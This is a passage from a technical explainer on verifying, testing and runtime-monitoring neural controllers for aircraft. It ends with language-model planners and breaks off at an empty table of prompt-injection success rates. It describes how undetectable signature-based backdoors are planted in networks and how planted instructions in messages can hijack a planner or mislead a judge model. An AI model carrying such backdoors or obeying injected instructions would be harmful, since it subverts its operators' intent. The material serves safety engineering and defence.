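Suppose collisions happen only when the aircraft flies slowly, which it does in 1 of 1,000 real encounters. The test makes half of its 10,000 encounters slow, and 30 of them end in a collision. Each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated probability of a collision per encounter is 30 × 0.002/10,000, or 6 in a million. An ordinary test of the same size would most likely have found no collisions.

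According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024), the estimate is right on average if the test can produce every failure that the real distribution can. Long encounters are difficult because the weight is a product of one ratio per time step. If each ratio is 0.8, the weight after 60 steps is about 0.0000015, so a few runs with unusually large weights can dominate the estimate. Delecki and colleagues train a network to choose the disturbances at each step based on the current state. On four simulated systems, this gave more accurate estimates than the methods they compared it with.

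Dietrich and colleagues derive a bound on the failure probability, rather than only an estimate, by drawing a share α of the runs from the suspected danger zone and the rest from the real distribution, so no run's weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). They tested the method on a cruise control whose starting states had been calculated to be safe if the car could brake at 8 meters per second squared, but the simulated car could brake at only 3. The bound approached the true collision probability, 0.85 percent, faster than the ordinary binomial bound. For a quadrotor that fails in about 1.37 percent of runs, a million simulations gave a bound of 1.38 percent, compared with 1.43 percent for the binomial method.

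Those failures are common, and the advantage disappears for very rare ones. At 95 percent confidence, the bound includes a term of at least 8.6/N for N runs. A claim of one in a billion would therefore take at least 8.6 billion runs, more than an ordinary test with no failures would need. Importance sampling can measure a known danger with fewer runs, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to rule out an unknown one, because failures outside the suspected zone turn up no more often than in an ordinary test.

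The same idea applies to controllers whose outputs are random, such as a language model that plans missions. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's weights so that it produces a rare output more often, then correct for the change when estimating the output's probability. They evaluated the method on more than 300 rare events, some with a probability of one in a billion, in models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The method accounts for randomness in the model's outputs but not for unexpected events in its environment.

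### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. Lee and colleagues applied it to prototypes of ACAS Xa. These prototypes are not the ACAS Xu networks, but the method treats the system as a black box, so it also works on networks.

A learning program controls the environment, which in these tests meant how the pilots maneuvered when they were not following an advisory. After each step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the maneuver it chose, which penalizes unlikely maneuvers. At the end of each simulation, it receives a reward for a collision or a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. Over thousands of simulations, it learns to choose maneuvers that lead to plausible collisions.

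The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and in 25 of 100 with three. Ordinary random simulation found none with the same computing time. In one of the three-aircraft cases, all three received conflicting coordination messages and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

The program deliberately chose the maneuvers, so the 18 percent is not a collision rate. Most of the cases were extremely unlikely in practice. Lee and colleagues note that in the other 82 situations, either no collision was possible or the search failed to find one. The ranking by likelihood also depends on the probability model of the pilots.

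Developers can also use the method to compare two systems. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting situations for collisions that happen with one system but not the other. They found collisions with only ACAS Xa in 10 situations and with only TCAS in 22, which fits ACAS Xa's lower overall collision rate. The results also give ACAS Xa's designers specific cases to study.

### Conformal prediction

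Conformal prediction turns a list of measured errors into a limit for the next one. For the taxiway camera, it works like this:

1. Collect n pictures that played no part in training, and measure the error in the network's position estimate for each.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Use the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit.

With 999 pictures and α = 1 percent, the limit is the 990th smallest error. Suppose the old pictures and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Then the next picture's error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it stays within the limit with a probability of at least 99 percent. This result requires no other assumption and no knowledge of the network.

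A closed-loop proof needs the error limit to hold throughout a taxi run, which involves hundreds of pictures. If the limit holds with 99 percent probability for each picture, an error beyond it could still occur in almost every run. Engineers can instead treat the largest error in a run as one measurement, but they then need at least 99 runs for a 99 percent guarantee per run, and about a million runs to keep the risk to at most one in a million.

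A conformal guarantee covers one random draw, not every input in a set as a proof does. It allows a share α of failures, and these may all occur on similar inputs. If 5 percent of the pictures are dark, the limit could fail for a fifth of them and the 99 percent guarantee would still hold. Geng and colleagues reduce this problem in their closed-loop analysis by calculating separate limits for different regions of the state space.

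Some verification tools now offer both deterministic and probabilistic guarantees. According to the description of NNV in Kaulen and colleagues' competition report, the tool's conformal mode handles larger networks and inputs than its other methods but gives only probabilistic guarantees. An assessor who reads "verified by NNV" therefore has to ask which mode produced the result.

### Attackers do not sample

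A low failure rate means a collision is unlikely when encounters arise by chance, but not necessarily when an attacker chooses them. Even if only one encounter in 21 million ends in a collision, someone who knows of such an encounter and controls the intruder can try to stage it every time.

Adaptive stress testing comes closest to imitating an attacker, but its reward favors likely disturbances. To look for attacks, engineers can remove that part of the reward and let the search try anything an attacker could physically do, such as shifting a position report by several miles.

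### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Even an intelligent search can be hopeless if the attacker trained the network. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) using digital signatures. A digital signature is a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key.

The attacker adds a part to the network that checks whether certain details of the input, such as the faintest differences in pixel brightness, form a valid signature. Almost every input fails this check, and on those inputs the network behaves exactly like the original. Someone with the secret key can slightly change any picture so that it passes, which makes the network give the answer the attacker wants. Anyone without the key who found an input on which the two networks differ would have forged a signature.

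The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that forging signatures is infeasible, which most of today's internet security also depends on. The second is that the testers can run the network as often as they like but cannot inspect its weights, where they might notice the added part.

A second construction hides the backdoor even from people who see all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for a narrower class of models, such as those with a random first layer that training leaves unchanged. The attacker draws this layer from a specially designed distribution instead of a truly random one. Telling the two apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

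If the verifier finds a proof, it still excludes any backdoor that would violate the constraint, apart from rounding effects. But to find a counterexample in a network that checks signatures, the verifier would have to forge a signature, so it would almost certainly time out. A camera image has plenty of room for a signature, but the five inputs of a collision-avoidance network have little. Engineers can avoid both constructions by training the network themselves with random numbers that no supplier can influence.

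### What a red team can show

A red team attacks a system on behalf of its owner. If it finds a failure, others can replay the attack to confirm it. Finding none doesn't show that none exists, because a team with more time, different skills or more access might have found one.

The 3/n formula does not apply to failed attacks, because a hundred failed attempts are not independent draws from the attacks that the aircraft will face. A real attacker can study the defenses and try something new. The team should therefore record what it tried, how long it spent and whether it had access to the weights.

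Engineers can make a statistical claim about a fixed attack program. Suppose a program gets 10,000 attempts per encounter to find a false position report that causes a collision. If it fails in all 300 encounters drawn at random from a stated set, the 3/n formula supports the claim that it succeeds in at most 1 percent of that set. Published attack rates for language models are the same kind of figure. Such a claim applies only to the program and number of attempts tested, and a better program can make it irrelevant.

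## Monitoring constraints while the controller runs

A monitor works with measurements from the flight in progress. It needs no formula for camera images and no distribution of encounters, so it can cover constraints that engineers can neither prove nor test well. A monitor is useful only under three conditions:

- the aircraft can measure the violation, or something that reliably comes before it
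- a finite stretch of measurements can settle whether the constraint holds
- enough time remains to prevent the harm

### What a finite observation can settle

Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, treat an execution as an endless sequence of states. A monitor has received only the beginning of that sequence. Its verdict is "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the constraint, "false" if every continuation violates it, and undecided otherwise.

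The constraint "the aircraft never comes within 500 feet of an intruder" is a safety property, so a distance of 480 feet makes the verdict permanently "false". While the distance stays above 500 feet, the verdict is undecided, because the next intruder may come closer. Monitoring can therefore detect a violation during a flight, but it can confirm that the constraint held only for a flight that has ended.

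By contrast, the verdict on "the aircraft eventually lands" becomes "true" at touchdown, but no observation can make it "false", because an aircraft that is still flying might land later.

A monitor can never reach a verdict on some constraints, such as "after every avoidance turn, the aircraft eventually returns to its route". Observation cannot refute this liveness property, because the aircraft may still return later, or confirm it, because the aircraft may fail to return after a future turn. Amjad and colleagues discuss a constraint of the same form, that every request eventually receives an acknowledgment, and conclude that no monitor will ever be useful for it. Adding a deadline makes such a constraint refutable.

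A constraint is monitorable if a monitor can reach a verdict on it, but definitions differ on when this must be possible. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) suggests that monitoring is arguably worthwhile only if at least one possible observation leads to a verdict. A stricter definition requires that a verdict remain possible whatever has happened so far. The constraint "either the operator switches off position reports before takeoff, or the aircraft keeps sending them forever" meets only the weaker definition. It is true if the operator switches the reports off, but otherwise no later observation can settle it, since a silent aircraft might still send another report. Its monitor could therefore run for a whole flight with no chance of raising an alarm.

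Checking a secrecy constraint requires comparing several executions. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) extends the definition of monitorability to such constraints by letting an observation be a finite set of partial executions. An onboard monitor observes only one flight, so it has to compute the others from a model.

### When the alarm has to come

An alarm at 480 feet is correct but useless. Suppose that an intruder is closing at 1,000 feet per second, the monitor checks the distance once a second, and the escape maneuver takes 15 seconds. In the worst case, the gap keeps closing at full speed until the maneuver is complete. The maneuver must then start by

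500 + 15 × 1,000 = 15,500 feet

A monitor with this threshold might check at 15,501 feet, raise no alarm, and check again at 14,501 feet, which is too late. The threshold has to include the second between checks:

500 + (15 + 1) × 1,000 = 16,500 feet

This still assumes that the monitor computes instantly. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, consider a monitor whose calculation can take up to the full time between checks, ε. They prove that it warns early enough if it looks ahead by 2ε + h, where h is the time needed to respond. In this example that is 17 seconds, which moves the threshold to 17,500 feet. If the measured distance can be off by 500 feet, it becomes 18,000 feet.

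A fixed threshold would cause needless alarms in slower encounters. A threshold of 3,700 feet is enough when the closing speed is 200 feet per second and computation is instant. The monitor can calculate the threshold from the current closing speed, but it then depends on a second measurement and on a limit to how quickly the intruder can speed up.

### Switching to a fallback controller

An alarm needs a response, and a human operator may be too slow to provide one. The Simplex architecture makes the response automatic. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three components:

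- a high-performance controller without any safety guarantee, here the neural network
- a fallback controller, simple enough to trust
- a monitor that decides which of the two controls the plant

Suppose an aircraft taxis toward a holding line it must not cross. The fallback brakes at 1 meter per second squared, so from speed v it needs v²/2 meters to stop. Once a second, the monitor calculates where the network's command would take the aircraft by the next decision, and lets the command through only if the aircraft could still stop before the line from there.

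At 5 meters per second, the aircraft needs 12.5 meters to stop. If it is 20 meters from the line and the network keeps the speed constant, it will be 15 meters away a second later, so the monitor accepts the command. At the next decision, the same command would leave only 10 meters, so the monitor switches to the fallback and the aircraft stops 2.5 meters short of the line.

The general proof has three steps:

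1. Engineers find a set of recoverable states, all of them safe, and prove that the fallback keeps the system inside this set indefinitely.
2. They prove that the monitor accepts a command only if the system is certain to stay in the set until the next decision.
3. If the system starts in the set, it therefore never leaves it, whichever controller is active.

None of these steps depends on the network's weights, so the aircraft would stop before the line even if the network contained a hidden trigger or output random numbers. It is possible to prove that the aircraft never crosses a holding line when the network, monitor and fallback operate together. Proving that the taxiing network alone never steers or drives the aircraft across one, whatever the camera shows, would require a formula for the images, which nobody has.

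The second constraint is also the one the hazard analysis required. But the proof depends on the braking model and on a trustworthy measurement of the distance to the line, which cannot come from the camera network. The proof also does not show that the aircraft will make progress. Engineers have to estimate from trials how often the fallback takes over and how much that disrupts the mission.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) recommends this design for aviation because certification normally involves tracing code back to requirements, which nobody can do for a learned component. It refers to ASTM F3269, a standard practice for bounding the flight behavior of unmanned aircraft that contain such components. Ancel et al. (2024) describe NASA flight tests of unmanned aircraft in which the assurance software ran independently of the unassured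 autopilot and could start a contingency maneuver automatically or through the pilot.

### Shields

Simplex switches the whole plant to another controller, while a shield replaces only the network's unsafe actions. Engineers work out in advance which actions are permitted in each state. An action is permitted if at least one permitted action will be available after it.

A collision-avoidance network suits this design because it scores all five advisories. If "clear of conflict" scores best but is not permitted, the aircraft can follow the permitted advisory with the next best score. Teuber and colleagues found thousands of regions in which VerticalCAS networks gave advisories outside a proven safe envelope. A shield built from that envelope could block those advisories in flight, if every state has a permitted advisory. The proof covers the table of permitted actions and the rule that enforces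 it. The network's performance with some choices removed has to be tested in simulation, because it was not trained under that restriction.

### Control-barrier-function filters

When commands are continuous, such as a speed or a steering angle, a filter can adjust them instead of replacing them. It uses a function h that is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones (the opposite sign from the barrier certificates described earlier). If the plant follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, a command u is acceptable when

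∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + γh(x) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which h changes. The condition lets h fall, but only at a rate that shrinks as h approaches zero. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which applies such filters to automated laboratories, gives the usual rule, which is to choose the acceptable command u that minimizes ‖u − u_AI‖², where u_AI is the network's command. The filter therefore leaves an acceptable command unchanged and otherwise makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition.

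For the holding line, let h be the remaining distance d and let the command be the speed v. Then h changes at the rate −v, and the condition becomes

v ≤ γd

With γ = 0.1 per second and the aircraft 50 meters from the line, the approach speed limit is 5 meters per second. The filter reduces a command of 8 to 5 and leaves a command of 3 unchanged. A larger γ lets the aircraft approach faster but requires stronger corrections near the line.

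The guarantee assumes that the filter measures and corrects continuously, but real commands come in steps. If γ is 1.5 and the filter acts once a second, it permits 6 meters per second at a distance of 4 meters, and the aircraft ends up 2 meters past the line. In this example, any γ up to 1 avoids the problem. The example also assumes that the speed can change instantly, so a real filter would have to include the braking distance in h. With several constraints, there may be states in which no single command satisfies all of them.

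### Temporal-logic monitors

Signal temporal logic is a language for constraints on measured quantities over time. Besides a verdict, its monitors compute a margin, which shows how far the flight is from a violation. If d(t) is the distance to the intruder, the margin of "d is at least 500 feet throughout the encounter" is

min over all times t of (d(t) − 500)

For "at some time within the next ten minutes", the monitor takes the maximum instead of the minimum. It takes the smaller margin when two conditions are joined by "and", and the larger when they are joined by "or". A positive margin means the constraint holds, and a negative one means it fails.

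Suppose distance readings taken one second apart are 2,000, 1,200, 700 and 900 feet, and the required minimum is 500 feet. The lowest reading leaves a margin of 200 feet. But if the distance can change by 1,000 feet per second, it could have dropped to 300 feet between the last two readings. A margin of at least 500 feet at every reading would rule out a violation between readings.

Margins are also hard to interpret when a constraint mixes units. For "the intruder is at least 5,000 feet away, or the aircraft turns at 1.5 degrees per second or more", the monitor compares feet with degrees per second. The sign is still correct, but engineers have to rescale the quantities before using the size of the margin as a warning.

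The monitor calculates the margin exactly for the readings it receives. To give a warning, it has to calculate the margin for an estimated future flight path. Cao and colleagues note that recent monitors use conformal prediction to bound the prediction error, and that the resulting guarantees hold only on average or in the long run.

### Checking a certificate during operation

A barrier certificate is hard to verify over every state, but an aircraft visits only a tiny fraction of them. Henzinger and colleagues therefore verify the certificate during operation, and only for the states that the system could reach in the next few seconds:

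1. Measure the current state.
2. Using the plant model and the limits on the commands, compute a region that contains every state reachable within the lookahead time. This does not require access to the controller.
3. If the region touches no unsafe state, continue.
4. If it does, find the certificate's boundary between the current state and the unsafe one, and check the certificate's conditions on the parts of the boundary inside the region. On each part, the certificate network's ReLUs are fixed, so the conditions are simple inequalities.
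5. If a condition fails, switch to a fallback.

The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another, with the controller making a decision every 0.1 seconds. An ordinary verifier proved two small certificates in 50 and 253 seconds, refuted a larger one, and had not finished checking another after two hours. In runs from 323 random starting states, the monitor found violations of the refuted certificate in 5 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 runs when it checked 20 seconds ahead. It also found violations of the certificate that the verifier had not finished checking.

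If the monitor raises no alarm, it has proved that the certificate's conditions hold on the path for the lookahead time, assuming that the plant model is right. The proof requires every calculation to finish before the next check. The calculations took less than 16 milliseconds on average, but the slowest ones could take longer than the average shows. Henzinger and colleagues expect more computation near the certificate's boundary, where the least time is available. They also warn that a fallback may not react in time if the system is already close to leaving the certified region.

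### Collecting evidence against a certificate

Cao and colleagues' monitor needs no plant model. It tests whether a learned certificate B still fits the system's behavior when random disturbances are present. A valid B must not increase on average from one step to the next, although it may rise by chance. Like the sequential test for collision rates, the monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. Each step of the run multiplies the score by

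1 + λδ

where δ is the change in B and the monitor sets the stake λ before the step. If the certificate is valid, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 during a run is again at most 5 percent.

With λ = 1/B, the score is the current value of B divided by its starting value, so the alarm sounds when B has grown twentyfold. Cao and colleagues' adaptive version increases λ when B has recently been rising. On a system whose certificate was invalid from the start, the adaptive version's alarm rate exceeded 5 percent for 79 percent of starting states, compared with 24 percent for the simple version. With valid certificates, the adaptive version's alarm rate was at most 0.9 percent for every starting state.

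They also connected the monitor to a learned robot arm controller and introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm locked. Of 180 runs with faults, the arm left the permitted workspace in 83 without the monitor and in 19 with it. The arm completed its task in 6.67 percent of runs without the monitor and 5.56 percent with it, so stopping the arm made it safer but did not help it complete its task more often.

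That result required a threshold that starts low and rises during the run. This threshold weakens the bound on false alarms from 10 percent to about 27 percent, although no fault-free run raised an alarm. With the constant threshold that keeps the 10 percent bound, 22 percent of the faulty runs left the workspace, compared with 11 percent with the rising threshold. Many of the runs that the monitor missed left within 35 to 39 steps, before it had accumulated enough evidence.

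An alarm from this monitor means that the certificate can no longer be relied on, though the system may still be safe. In another test, Cao and colleagues disturbed a system until its certificate became invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47 percent of a million runs, but no run left the safe region.

The false-alarm bound also applies to each run separately. At 5 percent per flight, a fleet could average up to 50 false alarms per 1,000 flights. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in those 1,000 flights to 5 percent would require raising the threshold from 20 to 20,000, and real faults would then take longer to detect.

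### A supervisor for safety and secrecy

In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues built a supervisor that enforces both safety and secrecy constraints. In their simulation, a neural network steers a quadrotor toward a series of targets. The quadrotor must stay inside a square region and below 3 meters per second along each axis. An observer who can measure the quadrotor's position to within 2 meters must never be able to tell whether it started in a secret area.

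The supervisor handles secrecy by simulating a second quadrotor, a twin that started outside the secret area. Every 0.1 seconds, it does the following:

1. Calculate where the network's command would take the real quadrotor. Reject the command if a barrier function shows that the quadrotor could no longer be sure of staying safe.
2. Look for a command that keeps the twin close enough to the real quadrotor for the observer to confuse the two, now and later. If there is none, reject the network's command.
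3. After a rejection, use precomputed fallback commands for both.

Zhong and colleagues proved that, with the supervisor, both constraints hold for any network. In 300 simulated 60-second flights from the secret area, the supervised quadrotor never violated either one. Without the supervisor, every flight broke the safety constraint and 28 percent revealed the secret.

The supervisor accepted only 31 percent of the network's commands, so the fallback was flying most of the time. The network was a poor one used only for demonstration, and a better one would probably need fewer corrections. The proof assumes exact measurements and a plant model without wind or other disturbances. It also applies only to an observer who watches positions, so radio traffic could still reveal the starting point.

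### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

None of these designs can tell whether a camera network's estimate is wrong, unless another sensor measures the same quantity. Engineers therefore also try to detect inputs on which the network is likely to fail. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three kinds of monitor for a network that locates the runway in images taken during landing:

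- An operating-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the stated ranges.
- An input monitor measures the image's brightness, color saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- A model monitor compares values inside the network with those recorded when the network was right.

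The monitors were tested on 2,212 synthetic runway images that the network had not been trained on. In the table, the two middle columns are percentages of all images, and the last column is calculated from those two.

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
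| Input | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41 percent of all images. The errors they caught made up 9.7 percent of all images, compared with about 8 percent if the same share of images had been rejected at random. An image that passes all three monitors is therefore only slightly more trustworthy than an unchecked one. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

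The input monitor does better at detecting damaged images. With strong noise, the network was wrong on 82 percent of images, and the monitor rejected every image. With moderate frosted blur, the network was wrong on 39 percent of images, and the monitor caught only about a sixth of those errors.

Better detectors may improve these figures, since the input monitor was deliberately simple. A more basic difficulty is that a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. An attacker can also alter an image so slightly that it still looks familiar. The operating-domain monitor was also incomplete, because the stated domain required clear daylight and the data contained no weather measurements.

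*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes another use for such detectors, which is to find gradual shifts across many inputs. Detecting a shift can trigger retraining and a review of the safety case. A false alarm is much less disruptive in this use because it leads to an investigation instead of an aborted landing.

### How monitors fail

**False alarms.** A five-hour flight with one check per second has 18,000 checks. If each check has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, the crew or operator can expect 18 false alarms per flight and will soon learn to ignore them. If the alarm triggers an automatic fallback, a false alarm may interrupt a maneuver that was going well. Rapid switching between the network and the fallback can also cause problems, so the monitor should return control to the network only after the danger has clearly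 passed.

Some violations develop faster than the monitor can respond, as with the robot arm. The monitor can also miss a violation because nobody measures the relevant quantity or because the plant model is too optimistic. For example, if the taxiing aircraft's brakes deliver half the assumed deceleration on a wet surface, the aircraft needs 25 meters to stop instead of 12.5, and the monitor switches too late.

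A verified filter guarantees safety only if the state it receives is correct. If a false position report puts the intruder several miles away, a monitor that uses the same report as the network calculates a safe distance and lets the network continue. Running two copies of the same software does not help either. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that redundant copies can share design faults, and calls for different algorithms or types of sensor. *GURU* (2026) cites the example of nuclear plants, where the main concern is faults common to every identical copy of the software.

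An independent radar would help, but the aircraft then needs a rule for when the radar and the reported position disagree. Using the smaller of the two distances protects it against a report that hides an intruder, but also lets an attacker trigger the fallback at will by faking a nearby intruder. Engineers therefore have to analyze how an attacker could exploit the fallback maneuver, including where it would take an aircraft that did not need it.

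Even a perfect monitor cannot prevent a collision if the aircraft has no safe fallback. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft in flight has to keep moving and may already be too close to an intruder to escape. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) studies a neural network autopilot for formation flight, with a runtime system that enforces both collision avoidance and a geofence, a boundary that the aircraft must not cross. When another aircraft closes in near the geofence, the only turn that avoids a collision may cross it. Engineers have to decide in advance which constraint takes priority, or keep the aircraft far enough from the geofence that both can be met.

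## Constraints on open-ended inputs such as language

An operator asks the aircraft's language-model planner to survey three fields and return before dark. While planning, the model reads weather reports, airfield notices and messages from other operators. Anyone who can get text into one of these can plant an instruction there, an attack called prompt injection. The hazard analysis therefore produces the constraint *the mission planner never obeys instructions planted in messages it reads*, which is an aspiration as worded.

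### Where each check fails

A proof requires a formula that identifies messages containing a planted instruction. The planner should follow the message "Eastfield is closed, divert to Northfield" if Eastfield's staff sent it, but not if an attacker did. The text is the same in both cases, so no formula about the text can distinguish them. Verifying the sender helps, but a genuine sender can unknowingly pass on planted text.

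"Obeys" is just as hard to define. A change of plan is not a reliable test of obedience, since the planner may change its plan because Eastfield really is closed, or keep it because it was already going to Northfield.

Tests cover almost none of the possible inputs to a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible messages of 100 tokens. Random sampling can still estimate how often the planner fails on ordinary messages, but not how often it fails on messages written by an attacker.

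A monitor would have to judge what a message means and whether the plan follows from it. In practice, the monitor is a second language model that reads the same planted text, which may mislead it too. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives a limit on how often such a judge is wrong. The limit holds only for the distribution of prompts and responses that the test sample came from, so engineers have to recalculate it when that distribution changes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which deals with imperfect judges, adds that any bias in the human labels behind a certificate carries over to the certificate.

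### Rice's theorem and networks of fixed size

Some researchers think verifying such constraints faces a barrier in principle. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. The theorem states that if some programs meet a condition on what they compute and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets that condition.

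The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can answer it for every program. For the planner, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program A.
2. Write a planner B that first runs A and, if A stops, obeys every planted instruction.
3. If A never stops, B never issues a plan, so it satisfies the constraint. If A stops, B violates it.
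4. A checker that worked for every planner would therefore reveal whether A stops, which is impossible.

This rules out a checker for all programs, but *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that the question may still be decidable for a particular program. A planner with fixed weights and limits on the length of its input and output always stops and has finitely many possible inputs, so a computer could in principle run it on all of them.

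The barrier to verifying such a planner is the amount of computation required. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied text classifiers built as transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They asked whether any input makes the network give a chosen answer, which is how a verifier searches for a counterexample. For inputs of unlimited length, the problem is undecidable for some of these networks. With a length limit it is decidable but at least NP-complete, like the queries about ACAS Xu. It is also decidable if the network stores every number in a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, but the worst cases then take exponential time.

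The argument from principle is stronger for a system that rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that a single fixed, finite system is decidable, though deciding it may be impractical. But no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. Engineers can avoid this problem by freezing the planner's weights, limiting its memory and number of steps, and treating each update as a new system. Melo and colleagues likewise recommend architectures that are certain to stop.

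Even a computer that could run the planner on all 10⁵⁰⁰ messages could not verify the constraint, because nobody has written a rule for deciding whether a plan is obedient.

### What verifiers have proved about sentences

The yearly verifier competition includes one benchmark on language, safeNLP. Ladner and colleagues describe its two small classifiers. One recognizes when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, a question that European law requires chatbots to answer truthfully. The other deals with medical queries. The designers built each proof task in four steps:

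1. Take a sentence and generate variants of it, with typing errors, changed words and complete rephrasings.
2. Use an existing language network, Sentence-BERT, to turn each variant into a point in a 30-dimensional space, called its embedding.
3. Find the smallest box that contains all these points.
4. Ask the verifier whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

Each classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU nodes and about 4,000 weights and biases, a third as many as an ACAS Xu network has. The benchmark has 1,080 such queries, with a limit of 20 seconds each.

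A box of this kind does not match the set of paraphrases, because it can contain points far from all the variants it encloses. Suppose there are only two dimensions and the variants lie along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The smallest box around them also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are far from every variant. In 30 dimensions a box has about a billion corners, and a few dozen variants can be close to only a few of those corners.

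In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call the mismatch between regions of the embedding space and the meaning of sentences the embedding gap. Usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a proved region correspond to any sentence, and real paraphrases may lie outside it. The region can also contain sentences with a different meaning. When they asked a language model to rephrase a user's question about whether the chatbot was human, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If that sentence falls inside the region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly treat it as asking whether the chatbot is human.

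A network's behavior is easier to verify over a smaller region of the embedding space, but a smaller region contains fewer unseen sentences. Casadio and colleagues found that regions built from variants of a sentence are easier to verify and contain more unseen sentences than fixed-size regions around it. Rotating a box-shaped region to follow the variants also makes it fit them more closely.

Even with a perfect box, the proof would not cover Sentence-BERT, because it starts from the embedding, while the attacker writes the text that Sentence-BERT embeds. For the aircraft, such a proof could show at most that a filter recognizes points close to known planted instructions.

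Engineers can define an exact set of sentences by listing the permitted substitutes for each word. With five choices for each of 20 words, the set contains about 95 trillion sentences. But an attacker can use words outside the list, and Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) call such constraints toy specifications in *Lumos*.

### Statistical certificates for language models

Chaudhary and colleagues argue that proofs about the weights do not scale to large language models, lose too much precision, and require access to weights that companies keep secret. They therefore certify a probability over a distribution of prompts, which the programmer describes in a language called *Lumos*. The programmer builds a graph whose nodes are, for example, questions or parts of a traffic scene, with links between related ones. The program picks random pieces of the graph and turns them into text or images.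 Because each prompt is drawn independently, the exact binomial limits used for collision rates also apply.

This method showed that Qwen-VL, a model that reads images and text, gave unsafe or incorrect answers at least 90 percent of the time in scenes with a right turn in the rain. It also showed, with 95 percent confidence, that the language model Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private email information when given prompts designed to extract it.

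Certificates of failure like these are more useful than certificates of success. Failure on a realistic set of scenes is enough to show that a model is unfit for use in them, but a pass doesn't rule out failure on a prompt that an attacker chooses.

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) applies a similar method to software agents that choose among external tools, such as competing weather services. An attacker can write a misleading tool description and revise it after each failure. The method treats the whole exchange as one trial and bounds the probability that the agent chooses correctly. The bound depends on the declared distribution of tools and attacks. Local robustness can't be used instead, because tool descriptions have no equivalent of "differs by at most δ".

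*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) examines how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a single fixed prompt. Most language models choose each token at random according to calculated probabilities, so the possible answers form a tree. Suppose that, after a certain message, the planner begins its plan with "divert" with probability 0.01 and then continues with "Northfield" with probability 0.02. If that diversion is the harm, this branch has a probability of 0.0002. The total probability of the harmful branches found so far is a guaranteed lower bound on the true probability of harm, because any branches not yet found can only add to it. The search uses the network's internal values to look for harmful branches first.

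In tests where each method could generate only 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so its lower bound on the rate of harmful answers was zero. Its upper bounds were between 4 and 28 percent. The tree search usually found a positive lower bound, but never more than about 1.3 in a million. The true rate could be anywhere between these lower and upper bounds.

Any positive lower bound refutes a constraint that contains the word "never", but no lower bound can show that the planner is safe. The method relies on a classifier, a word list or a person to decide which answers are harmful, and it assumes that a harmful answer stays harmful whatever follows. That assumption would fail if the planner stated a harmful plan and retracted it in the next sentence.

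### Measured success rates of planted instructions

Since early 2026, Anthropic has published detailed success rates for planted instructions in the system cards that accompany its new models. VentureBeat summarized the February card for Claude Opus 4.6, and the agency Digital Applied (2026) summarized the June card for Claude Fable 5.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
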